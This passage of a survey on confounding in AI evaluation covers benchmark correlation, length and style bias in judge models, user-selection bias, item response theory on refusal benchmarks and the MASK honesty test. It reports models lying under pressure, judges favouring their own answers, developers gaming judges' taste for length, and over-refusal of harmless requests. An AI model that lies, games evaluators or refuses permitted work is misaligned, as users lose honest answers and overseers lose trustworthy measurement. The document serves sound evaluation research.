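Evaluators who can't measure the target directly often use another benchmark with the same label. That works only if the two measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings were consistent across benchmarks sharing a capability label, such as reasoning or knowledge, but that safety benchmarks agreed only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs with the same label had correlations near or below zero. They had first dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four with formatting problems.

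They repeated the comparison with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers first by giving each model a single underlying ability for both benchmarks, then by giving it a separate ability for each. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should barely improve the predictions. Among pairs with the same label, separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks.

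Some safety benchmarks seem to belong with capability benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. One example is a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection, in which a model uses attributes such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned more about real income inequalities may reproduce them in its predictions and so score worse, which would explain why this test correlates more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

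Desai and colleagues regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two share a concept and whether they share a format. Both mattered, but format had twice the coefficient (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a judge model scored the benchmark, its coefficient was 0.526 and a shared concept no longer raised the correlation. AgentHarm's +0.72 correlation with jailbreak safety may therefore partly reflect a shared format, since judge models scored both, and replacing an OpenAI judge with Gemini does not remove that similarity.

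Desai and colleagues found higher agreement among capability benchmarks than among safety benchmarks, but they acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability, which may drive results on many benchmarks whatever their labels. The figures from 2024 show how much this could matter. If twelve benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.675, each correlates with their first component at about 0.84. Removing that component would lower the correlation between any two benchmarks from 0.675 to −0.09. Capability benchmarks may therefore agree mainly because they all reflect general ability, and safety benchmarks may look less consistent partly because they reflect it less.

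Desai and colleagues suggest that future work could subtract the first principal component of all the benchmarks. Since 39 of the 56 are safety benchmarks, that component could contain some of the safety differences the adjustment is meant to preserve. Researchers would avoid this by building the component from the 17 capability benchmarks alone, as Ren and colleagues did with their twelve. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so others can run the adjustment without testing the models again.

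## Adjusting preference judgments for length and user selection

Developers often measure alignment by asking people or a judge model which of two answers they prefer. A model's *win rate*, the share of these comparisons it wins, is a proxy for how well it does what people want, and it is the basis for claims that many new training methods improve alignment. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between judges' preferences and more concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. It also found that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety.

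Length is the most studied element of style. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) found that the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

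### Predicting the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and used it to predict what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the probability that the model wins is

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\big(\Delta L / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

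The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%. ΔL is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains little from extra length. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. To get the adjusted win rate, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

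Suppose a model answers 800 equally difficult instructions. On half of them its answers are as long as the baseline's, and it wins 43%. On the other half they are 600 characters longer, and it wins 62%. Its raw win rate is 52.5%, so it seems slightly better than the baseline.

The standard deviation of the length difference is 300 characters, so the length feature is 0 for the first half and tanh(2) = 0.96 for the second. On the logistic scale, a 43% chance of winning is −0.28 and a 62% chance is +0.49. The model term is therefore −0.28, and the length coefficient is (0.49 + 0.28) ÷ 0.96 = 0.80. Setting the length term to zero gives a predicted win rate of 43% for every instruction, so the model now seems worse than the baseline.

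This conclusion assumes that the model won more often on the second half because its answers were longer. If the longer answers also contained more useful information, some of those wins reflect better answers, and the regression subtracts them too. Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator between the choice of model and the verdict, so they intend to remove its whole contribution. Whether they should depends on what the extra text contains.

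On the March 2024 leaderboard, the adjustment mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A tuned Mistral model with answers more than twice as long fell eight places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

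Arena voters may also favour long answers, so removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts could have lowered the agreement. The agreement rose instead, which suggests the judge rewarded length more than the voters did. Dubois and colleagues also suspect that some developers of open models exploited the judge's bias towards long answers.

A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting a model's worst answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. They also tried calculating separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and averaging the two, but this was far easier to exploit because one group could contain very few answers.

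### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes and called it *style control*. Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength β and predicts the winner from the difference in strengths. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, style control adds terms for differences in style:

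$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k Z_k\Big)$$

The features Z are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divide the length difference by the answers' combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) then differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

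Length had by far the largest coefficient. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

Style control uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's regression fits a separate one for each. This makes the estimate more stable but assumes that extra length affects votes equally for every model. Dubois and colleagues could compare their adjusted judge with human votes, but style control adjusts the human votes themselves, which leaves no outside standard to check the result against. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and could miss factors that both improve and lengthen an answer, such as step-by-step reasoning.

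Arena, as the site is now called, still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to the style-control features. Scale AI launched a competing leaderboard in 2025. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, its ranking also adjusts for loading time, which affects a user's impression but isn't part of the answer.

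### Changing only the requested length

A simple test of these adjustments is to ask one model for answers of different lengths. If the adjustment removes the influence of length, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the adjusted win rate should stay the same. Dubois and colleagues ran this test on their own method, with the following win rates:

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, detailed |
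|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |

The adjustment worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and well for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, the win-rate gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points. Percentage points understate the improvement because win rates move more easily near 50%. Asking for detail multiplied the model's odds of winning by 2.9 before the adjustment and by 1.9 after, so much of the effect remained.

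*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar test on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers at Meta and New York University had trained to obey word limits. Changing only the word limit moved the model's adjusted win rate from 23% to 29%. A similar gap separated Claude 3 Sonnet from Mistral Medium on the March 2024 leaderboard, with six other models in between. The researchers conclude that developers can still manipulate the adjusted score. They propose stating a word limit in every instruction and counting any longer answer as a loss.

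Manipulation is one explanation, but a model that has to answer in very few words may also give worse answers. The adjusted win rate should then change, because quality has changed as well as length.

### When length is part of quality

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges mostly reward information, which longer answers usually contain more of. They split an answer's quality into *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

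One experiment tripled the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers without adding information by pasting each answer three times. The win rate against the original answers fell below 50%. Asking for long answers full of loosely related details also lowered the win rate. The judge therefore does not reward length as such, although it may have penalized the repetition enough to hide a small preference for longer text.

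Hu and colleagues also had 25 people who work with language models compare the answers, first with AlpacaEval's ordinary baseline answers and then with baseline answers from the same length band, such as 200 to 400 words. The second comparison, which controls for length by design, is their proposed replacement for the regression.

| Answers | Judge, raw | Judge, adjusted | People, ordinary baseline | People, baseline of similar length |
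|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8% | 38.6% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 13.2% | 31.0% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 42.7% | 38.5% | 45.5% | 40.0% |

In comparisons with the ordinary baseline, the raw win rate is within about five points of the human win rate in every row, while the adjusted rate for concise answers is 20 to 24 points higher than the human rate. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the regression is unreliable, but the human and adjusted rates measure different things. The people were comparing short answers with long ones, whereas the adjusted rate is a prediction for answers of equal length.

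The last column is a fairer comparison. For detailed answers, the adjusted rate is within four points of the rate in that column for all three models. For concise answers, it is too high by about 6 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 18 for Llama and 22 for Qwen. This is probably because a model told to be concise rarely gives answers as long as the baseline's, so the regression has little data at equal lengths and has to extrapolate. The comparison is still imperfect because Hu and colleagues shortened the baseline's answers, while the regression in effect lengthens the model's, and Llama might give better answers when it has more room.

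An evaluator who wants to know which answers people prefer should use the raw win rate, since people also prefer detail. The adjusted rate is more useful for checking whether a training method improved a model beyond making it wordier. Hu and colleagues tested this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and found that most of the improvement remained after controlling for length. The training raised a 70-billion-parameter model's win rate by 8.3 points against the ordinary baseline and by 7.0 points against a baseline of similar length. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points.

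The same distinction applies to judges that rate honesty. If a model's answers are longer because they state how uncertain it is, adjusting for length would penalise the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Evaluators could add padding to some answers and caveats of the same length to others to see which the judge rewards.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge model may also favour its own answers. Rating them highly doesn't prove this, because a good judge may also write good answers. Researchers can control for quality by having several judges assess the same answers. Wang and colleagues, for example, had Gemini regrade jailbreak answers that an OpenAI model had graded.

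Dubois and colleagues tried it on a small scale in 2024. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, according to three judges.

| Judge | Answers by Claude 3 Opus | Answers by Mistral Large | Answers by GPT-4 (June 2023) | Answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
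| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave them. It also rated the other three models higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, by an average of 6.9 points. Subtracting that average leaves about 6 points of apparent self-preference. With Claude as the comparison judge and Claude's own answers excluded, the estimate is about 4 points.

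All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Mistral Large placed Claude above itself. Self-preference of this size would matter mainly between closely matched models. The estimate is rough because it comes from three judges and a handful of models that are now old. Comparing judges also controls for the quality of the answers but not for the judges' stylistic preferences. Mistral Large may write in a certain style of explanation and score that style higher regardless of which model produced it. To separate self-preference from a preference for style, an evaluator would need answers in the same style from other models and an independent check of quality, such as whether a program passes its tests.

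### When users choose the model they judge

Arena picks the two models for each vote and reweights the votes to correct for unequal sampling, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. In ordinary use, people choose a model themselves and then rate it, so whatever led them to choose it may also affect the rating.

Suppose 50 demanding and 50 easygoing users choose between models A and B, and both groups find B better. Easygoing users are satisfied with A 80% of the time and with B 90%. Demanding users are satisfied with A 40% of the time and with B 50%. If 40 of the demanding users choose B and 40 of the easygoing users choose A, satisfaction in the usage log will be 72% for A and 58% for B. Assigning the models at random would give 60% for A and 70% for B.

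An evaluator could adjust for how demanding users are, but logs seldom record it. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, solve the problem with a small randomised experiment and a simulator that reruns models on stored requests:

1. In the experiment, chance decides which model answers each request. The evaluator uses the resulting ratings to fit a scoring rule r(x, m), the average rating of output m for request x.
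2. The simulator generates each candidate model's outputs for the stored requests.
3. The evaluator scores these outputs with the rule and averages the scores for each model.

In symbols, the value of model a for request x is

$$q(x,a) = E_{M \sim \text{sim}(x,a)}\big[r(x,M)\big]$$

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this recovers the average rating each model would get under random assignment. The proof does not use the logs, so confounding in the logs cannot invalidate it. But a scoring rule fitted to a small experiment is imprecise, and the logs may contain thousands of ratings that could make it more precise.

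One way to combine the logs with the experimental data is to fit the rule to both at once, weighting errors on the logs by λ and errors on the experimental data by 1 − λ. The evaluator picks the λ whose fitted rule best predicts experimental ratings held out from the fit. If the logs are badly biased, λ should be near zero.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several such methods on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles. They had each method recommend a model for each held-out article and measured its *regret*, the average loss in rating compared with the best choice.

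| Logged ratings | Experimental ratings | Regret, experiment only | Regret, best method using logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The logs helped when the experiment had 20 ratings and made no real difference when it had 200. Even the benefit at 20 is uncertain, because the experiment-only method ignores the logs and its regret still differed by about as much (0.003) between the two rows with 20 ratings. The last column also favours the logs, because it takes the best of several methods after the fact.

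The logs were more useful for estimating each model's average rating, which is what a leaderboard reports. With 20,000 logged ratings and 100 to 800 experimental ones, the typical error was 0.084 using the experiment alone and 0.048 using the weighted combination. The error fell to 0.020 with a method that uses the logs only to reduce each answer to a few informative features, then fits the experimental ratings to those features. This method was the worst of the six at recommending a model for each article.

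Its success also depends on whether the features track the target. In a second test, on software repairs, the features described the size and focus of each repair. They explained 35% of the variance in the target when the target consisted only of such qualities, but 8% when it gave full weight to whether the repair worked. In the latter case, the feature-based method did clearly worse than methods that used the logged ratings directly. Both tests used real model outputs, but Jin and Syrgkanis constructed the logs and experiments by resampling those outputs, so the tests provide little evidence about how strongly real logs are confounded.

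The proof also requires that a user's hidden traits affect the output only through the recorded request. This assumption is reasonable for a single answer. In a longer conversation, a demanding user will object to a poor first answer and so change the later ones. A simulator that replays stored requests cannot reproduce what that user would have written to a different model.

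## Matching models on ability, item by item

Regression adjusts for a confounder by assuming how it affects the scores, for example that each extra point of capability adds the same amount. *Matching* avoids that assumption by comparing only cases with similar values of the confounder, as Hu and colleagues did when they compared answers from the same length band. Educational testers use matching to check individual exam questions. They compare candidates of equal ability from two groups to see whether one group gets a question right more often. If it does, the question probably depends on something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers now apply the same check to safety benchmarks, where the candidates are language models and the right answer is usually a refusal.

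### Difficulty and discrimination

Matching on ability requires an estimate of each model's ability. *Item response theory* provides one by modelling every answer to every item (a single prompt or question). In the common two-parameter version, the probability that model i passes item j is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

θ is the model's ability, which on a refusal benchmark means its tendency to refuse. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's *discrimination*, a, is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.

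Suppose two items have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has a discrimination of 0.5. A model with an ability of 1 passes the first item 88% of the time, and a model with an ability of −1 passes it 12% of the time. For the second item, the figures are 62% and 38%, so an answer to it is much weaker evidence of which model is safer.

The analyst estimates the abilities and item parameters together from the table of passes and failures. The estimated abilities usually rank models in much the same order as their pass rates do. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the formula to six safety benchmarks and found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between ability and pass rate. This agreement does not show that a benchmark measures a single property, because a formula with one ability per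 model reduces almost any mixture of items to something close to an average.

Estimating the item parameters takes more models than most panels contain. If, in a small panel, every model above some ability passes an item and every other model fails it, the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, randomly divided a panel of up to 192 models in two and fitted each half separately. The 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of it in the other. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 76%.

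### Comparing models of equal ability

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if models from two groups pass it at different rates despite having the same ability. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure tests for this by sorting the models into ability bands and comparing the groups within each band. The table gives invented results for 24 models from developer X and 24 from developer Y.

| Ability band | Malware prompt, X passes | Malware prompt, Y passes | Forgery prompt, X passes | Forgery prompt, Y passes |
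|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 12 |
| Middle | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| High | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 4 |
| All | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

The procedure combines the bands into one odds ratio:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

In band s, A and B are the numbers of X's models that pass and fail, C and D are the corresponding numbers for Y, and N is the number of models in the band, which is always 16 here. For the malware prompt, the top line is (1×9 + 4×4 + 9×1) ÷ 16 and the bottom line is (3×3 + 4×4 + 3×3) ÷ 16. Both equal 34 ÷ 16, so the ratio is 1 and there is no DIF. X's models pass this prompt more often only because more of them have high ability.

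On the forgery prompt, the two developers have the same overall pass rate, but Y's models do better in every band. The ratio is 25 ÷ 49, or 0.51, so the odds of passing are about half as high for X's models as for equally able models from Y. With only 48 models, a ratio this far from 1 would arise by chance about a third of the time.

DIF also doesn't show what caused it. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured DIF between languages for MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. One of the largest values was for a request for help with hot-wiring a car. Models answered it much more readily in Bengali because it had been mistranslated as a question about warming up a car.

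Such differences between languages are common in capability tests too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found significant DIF relative to English in 48.3% of the items tested in MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems.

### One ability or several in HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) used both techniques to audit HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by researchers at Stanford University. It tested whether a single property, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, underlies the leaderboard's scores. Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure that property. On three of them, the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too few failures to analyse. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, separated the models well enough.

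Stewart and colleagues dropped two HarmBench items, leaving 398. Of these, 199 "standard" items are direct harmful requests, 99 "contextual" items are harmful requests within a longer scenario, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had graded each reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks.

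If one property drives all the answers, a formula with one ability per model should predict them about as well as a formula with several. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several formulas to the rest and used them to predict the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

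| Formula | Abilities per model | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Same discrimination for every item | 1 | 0.330 |
| Two-parameter, plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, every item can depend on both abilities | 2 | 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, one ability per item type | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one ability per harm topic | 7 | 0.255 |

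The best formula with one ability typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 72%, compared with 77% for the formula with one ability per item type. The latter did better in all five random splits of the data. Seven abilities predicted hardly better than three, so Stewart and colleagues preferred three.

The figure of 0.470 makes the case for a single ability look weaker than it is. The two-parameter formula includes equal discrimination as a special case, so a successful fit should match the training answers at least as well as equal discrimination does. But the fit statistics that Stewart and colleagues report imply a training log-loss of about 0.47 for the two-parameter formula and 0.31 for equal discrimination. The fitting procedure must therefore have found a poor solution for the two-parameter formula. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, which is the one Stewart and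 colleagues make.

Copyright items account for much of the separation. Models' abilities on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, while copyright ability correlated at 0.451 with standard ability and 0.603 with contextual ability. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A weak model may pass a copyright item because it can't reproduce the text, much as an agent can look safe on AgentHarm because it can't operate the tools.

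Without the copyright items, the gap shrank but did not disappear. The log-loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with separate abilities for standard and contextual items, and it was lower with separate abilities in all five splits. However, the one-ability version used the two-parameter formula, which had fitted the full set poorly. A better one-ability formula might close some of the remaining gap.

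A second ability need not be a second safety property. Contextual items are longer, so they may partly separate models by how well they read. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) found a similar effect from response habits in 1,348 models on BBH, a reasoning benchmark. When it grouped items by which models got them right, neighbouring items often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Stewart and colleagues claim only that some structure remains in HarmBench after they remove the copyright items, not that they have found two distinct properties.

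### Differences between OpenAI and Anthropic models

In the audit, Stewart and colleagues also tested whether an item's results depend on who developed the model. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, which had similar average pass rates (86.6% and 88.9%). To set the cut-offs, they simulated 5,000 data sets in which the developer made no difference. An item failed the strict test if its actual odds ratio was more extreme than the most extreme simulated ratio for any item in 95% of the simulations. It failed the lenient test if its actual ratio was more extreme than its own simulated ratio in 95% of them.

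| Models matched on | Items failing the strict test | Items failing the lenient test | Lenient failures expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single HarmBench score | 13 | 94 | about 20 |
| Separate score for each item type | 1 | 50 | about 20 |

A regression that treated ability as continuous instead of banded gave similar strict counts, 17 and 2. Stewart and colleagues interpreted the fall from 13 to 1 as consistent with an effect of combining different behaviours into one score. Suppose X's models pass 50% of the 100 copyright items and 90% of the 300 other items, while Y's models pass 80% of both, so all of them score 80% overall. If the analyst matches them on that total, the copyright items will appear biased against X and the other items against Y, even though no individual item is unusual.

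In this example, X's models really are worse at withholding copyrighted text, but matching within each item type makes the flags disappear because it moves the difference from the items into the matching score. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that scores for each type can absorb real differences between developers in this way. If every item had its own ability score, no DIF could appear. The result is good evidence that the single score hides different profiles, but it is not evidence that the two developers' models are equally safe on each type.

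The lenient counts also suggest that matching by type did not remove everything. They fell by about half but were still two and a half times what chance would produce. Some of the excess may be spurious, because the simulations treat models as independent even though models from the same developer share training methods.

All such tests assume that most items treat the groups alike, since the matching score comes from the same items. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF between languages. Their method fixes the scale using the 40 prompts that look most stable. When half of the prompts had DIF, in equal numbers in each direction, only 4% of those picked were affected. When all the affected prompts were harder outside English, 60% of those picked were affected, which is worse than picking at random. If most HarmBench items favoured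 one developer's style of refusing, that style would likewise show up in the matching score as a stronger tendency to refuse.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, reduce the circularity by splitting models by publisher. They use one half of the models to find the items with the least DIF between model families, such as Llama and Qwen, then score the other half on those items. On MMLU, this reversed the order of 40.7% of the cross-family pairs that had scored within one percentage point of each other. Random subsets of the same number of items typically reversed 16.3%. They found a similar excess on three of four other capability benchmarks, even after matching the models on 16 to 128 abilities. The method needs large panels of models, and theirs had at least 1,823 per benchmark.

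In the HarmBench audit, an ability band contains on average seven OpenAI models and fewer than four from Anthropic. If three of four models pass an item, the odds are 3 to 1, and changing one pass to a fail makes them even. Zhang and colleagues tried the Mantel-Haenszel procedure on MultiJail with 61 model configurations and got no usable value in about 32% of cases, because some bands were empty or nearly empty. With groups this small, the lack of a flag is weak evidence that an item works the same way for both developers' models.

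The judges could also have produced some of the 13 flags. A reply passed only if both gave it full marks, so a refusal that one judge considered slightly too informative counted as a failure. If one developer trains its models to decline briefly and the other trains them to decline and then explain the background, the judges could score equally cautious models differently. One of the judges was an OpenAI model. Stewart and colleagues have not rescored the replies with HarmBench's original classifier, which would help to check this.

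### Why MultiJail looks one-dimensional

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. They collected 1.9 million replies to MultiJail by running each prompt ten times on each configuration, and used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the replies were safe. They then used factor analysis to look for shared patterns in which prompts models fail. The strongest pattern accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next, and by convention a ratio above 3 indicates one main dimension.

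They also calculated residual correlations between prompts after allowing for each model's overall ability. These averaged 0.027 between prompts about the same kind of harm and 0.004 between prompts about different kinds, both far below the usual warning level of 0.2. This is good evidence that the harm topics in MultiJail do not need separate scores, although a few prompts could cluster together without raising the averages much.

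The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they used different standards. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one dimension dominates, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether additional dimensions improve predictions, and both can be true of the same data. If we treat HarmBench's three item types as three variables, the correlations between them imply a ratio of about 3.9, so HarmBench might also count as one-dimensional by the MultiJail standard.

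The prompts also differ, in that none of MultiJail's 18 harm categories is copyright. MultiJail's prompts are mostly short, direct questions like HarmBench's standard items. On HarmBench, correlations between abilities for topics other than copyright were generally between 0.65 and 0.85. Both studies therefore suggest that a model that refuses requests about one kind of harm tends to refuse requests about others, with copyright the clearest exception.

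The choice of models may have strengthened the single dimension in MultiJail. The 61 configurations came from 16 base models run at different sampling settings, and 16 of the configurations were versions of Grok. Grok configurations gave unsafe replies 5.3% to 28.1% of the time, while no other configuration exceeded 11.8%. If a few configurations fail on many prompts and the others rarely fail, almost any two prompts will seem to measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per base model and found nearly the same ability rankings, but this check does not cover the eigenvalue ratio of 7.37.

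On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline evidence. They ran each XSafety prompt only once, so random variation in the replies may have obscured a single underlying dimension. Random variation would not explain the HarmBench result, because extra abilities improve predictions of hidden answers only if they capture a real pattern.

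Even if refusals form one dimension, it may not be what an evaluator wants to measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated abilities on eight safety benchmarks for 134 models. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers therefore call the shared dimension "refusal strictness".

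MultiJail could have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English prompts, it classed 45 as benign or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses these prompts still counts as safe. An evaluator could check for this by matching models on how often they refuse harmless requests and then comparing how often they refuse harmful ones.

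## Separating honesty and faithful reasoning from correct answers

A language model that learns more facts will usually score higher on a test of truthfulness, whether or not it has become more honest. It may also score lower on a test of whether its written reasoning is genuine, because it needs the reasoning less. Correctness confounds both proxies, so researchers have redesigned the honesty test and examined the reasoning behind right and wrong answers separately.

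### Truthfulness and honesty

A truthfulness test compares a model's answers with the facts. Suppose model A never learned the US poverty rate and gives a wrong figure, while model B learned it but gives a wrong figure to suit the press release it is writing. Both answers are marked wrong, though only B contradicted what it had learned. If a larger version of A learns the figure, its score improves without any change in honesty. Scores on TruthfulQA, one such test, were among those most closely correlated with capability in the 2024 *Safetywashing* study.

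Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared a model's statements with its own beliefs instead. By a belief they mean an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to say otherwise. A lie is a statement that contradicts this belief, made with the intent to deceive. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and the test has three steps:

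1. The evaluator gives the model a *pressure prompt*, a realistic task in which a false statement would be useful.
2. In separate conversations, the evaluator asks about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that the belief is stable.
3. A judge model reduces each reply to a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values.

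The model is honest on an example if its statement matches its belief, and it lies if they differ. If it evades the question or has no consistent belief, the example counts as neither honest nor a lie. Accuracy is a separate score for whether the belief matches the facts. Model A is inaccurate but honest if it repeats its mistaken figure under pressure, and model B is accurate but lies.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4%. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its previous answer was a lie, and its replies matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases. The test doesn't check intent directly, because the scenarios are supposed to supply it. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 points and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8, which further supports the test. Each comparison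 uses the same model with and without the instruction, so a difference in capability can't explain the change.

Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.873) but less honest (−0.599), with honesty measured as the share of examples without a lie. If the models were independent, the 95% interval for the honesty correlation would run from about −0.80 to −0.28.

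Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in honesty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had accuracies of 80.1% and 79.4%, but Claude lied on 33.4% of the examples and Gemini on 48.4%. MASK therefore measures something that accuracy scores don't capture. But it isn't independent of capability, since compute accounts for about 36% of the variance in honesty ranks. An evaluator using MASK to predict honest conduct would still have to adjust for capability.

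### Models without a belief

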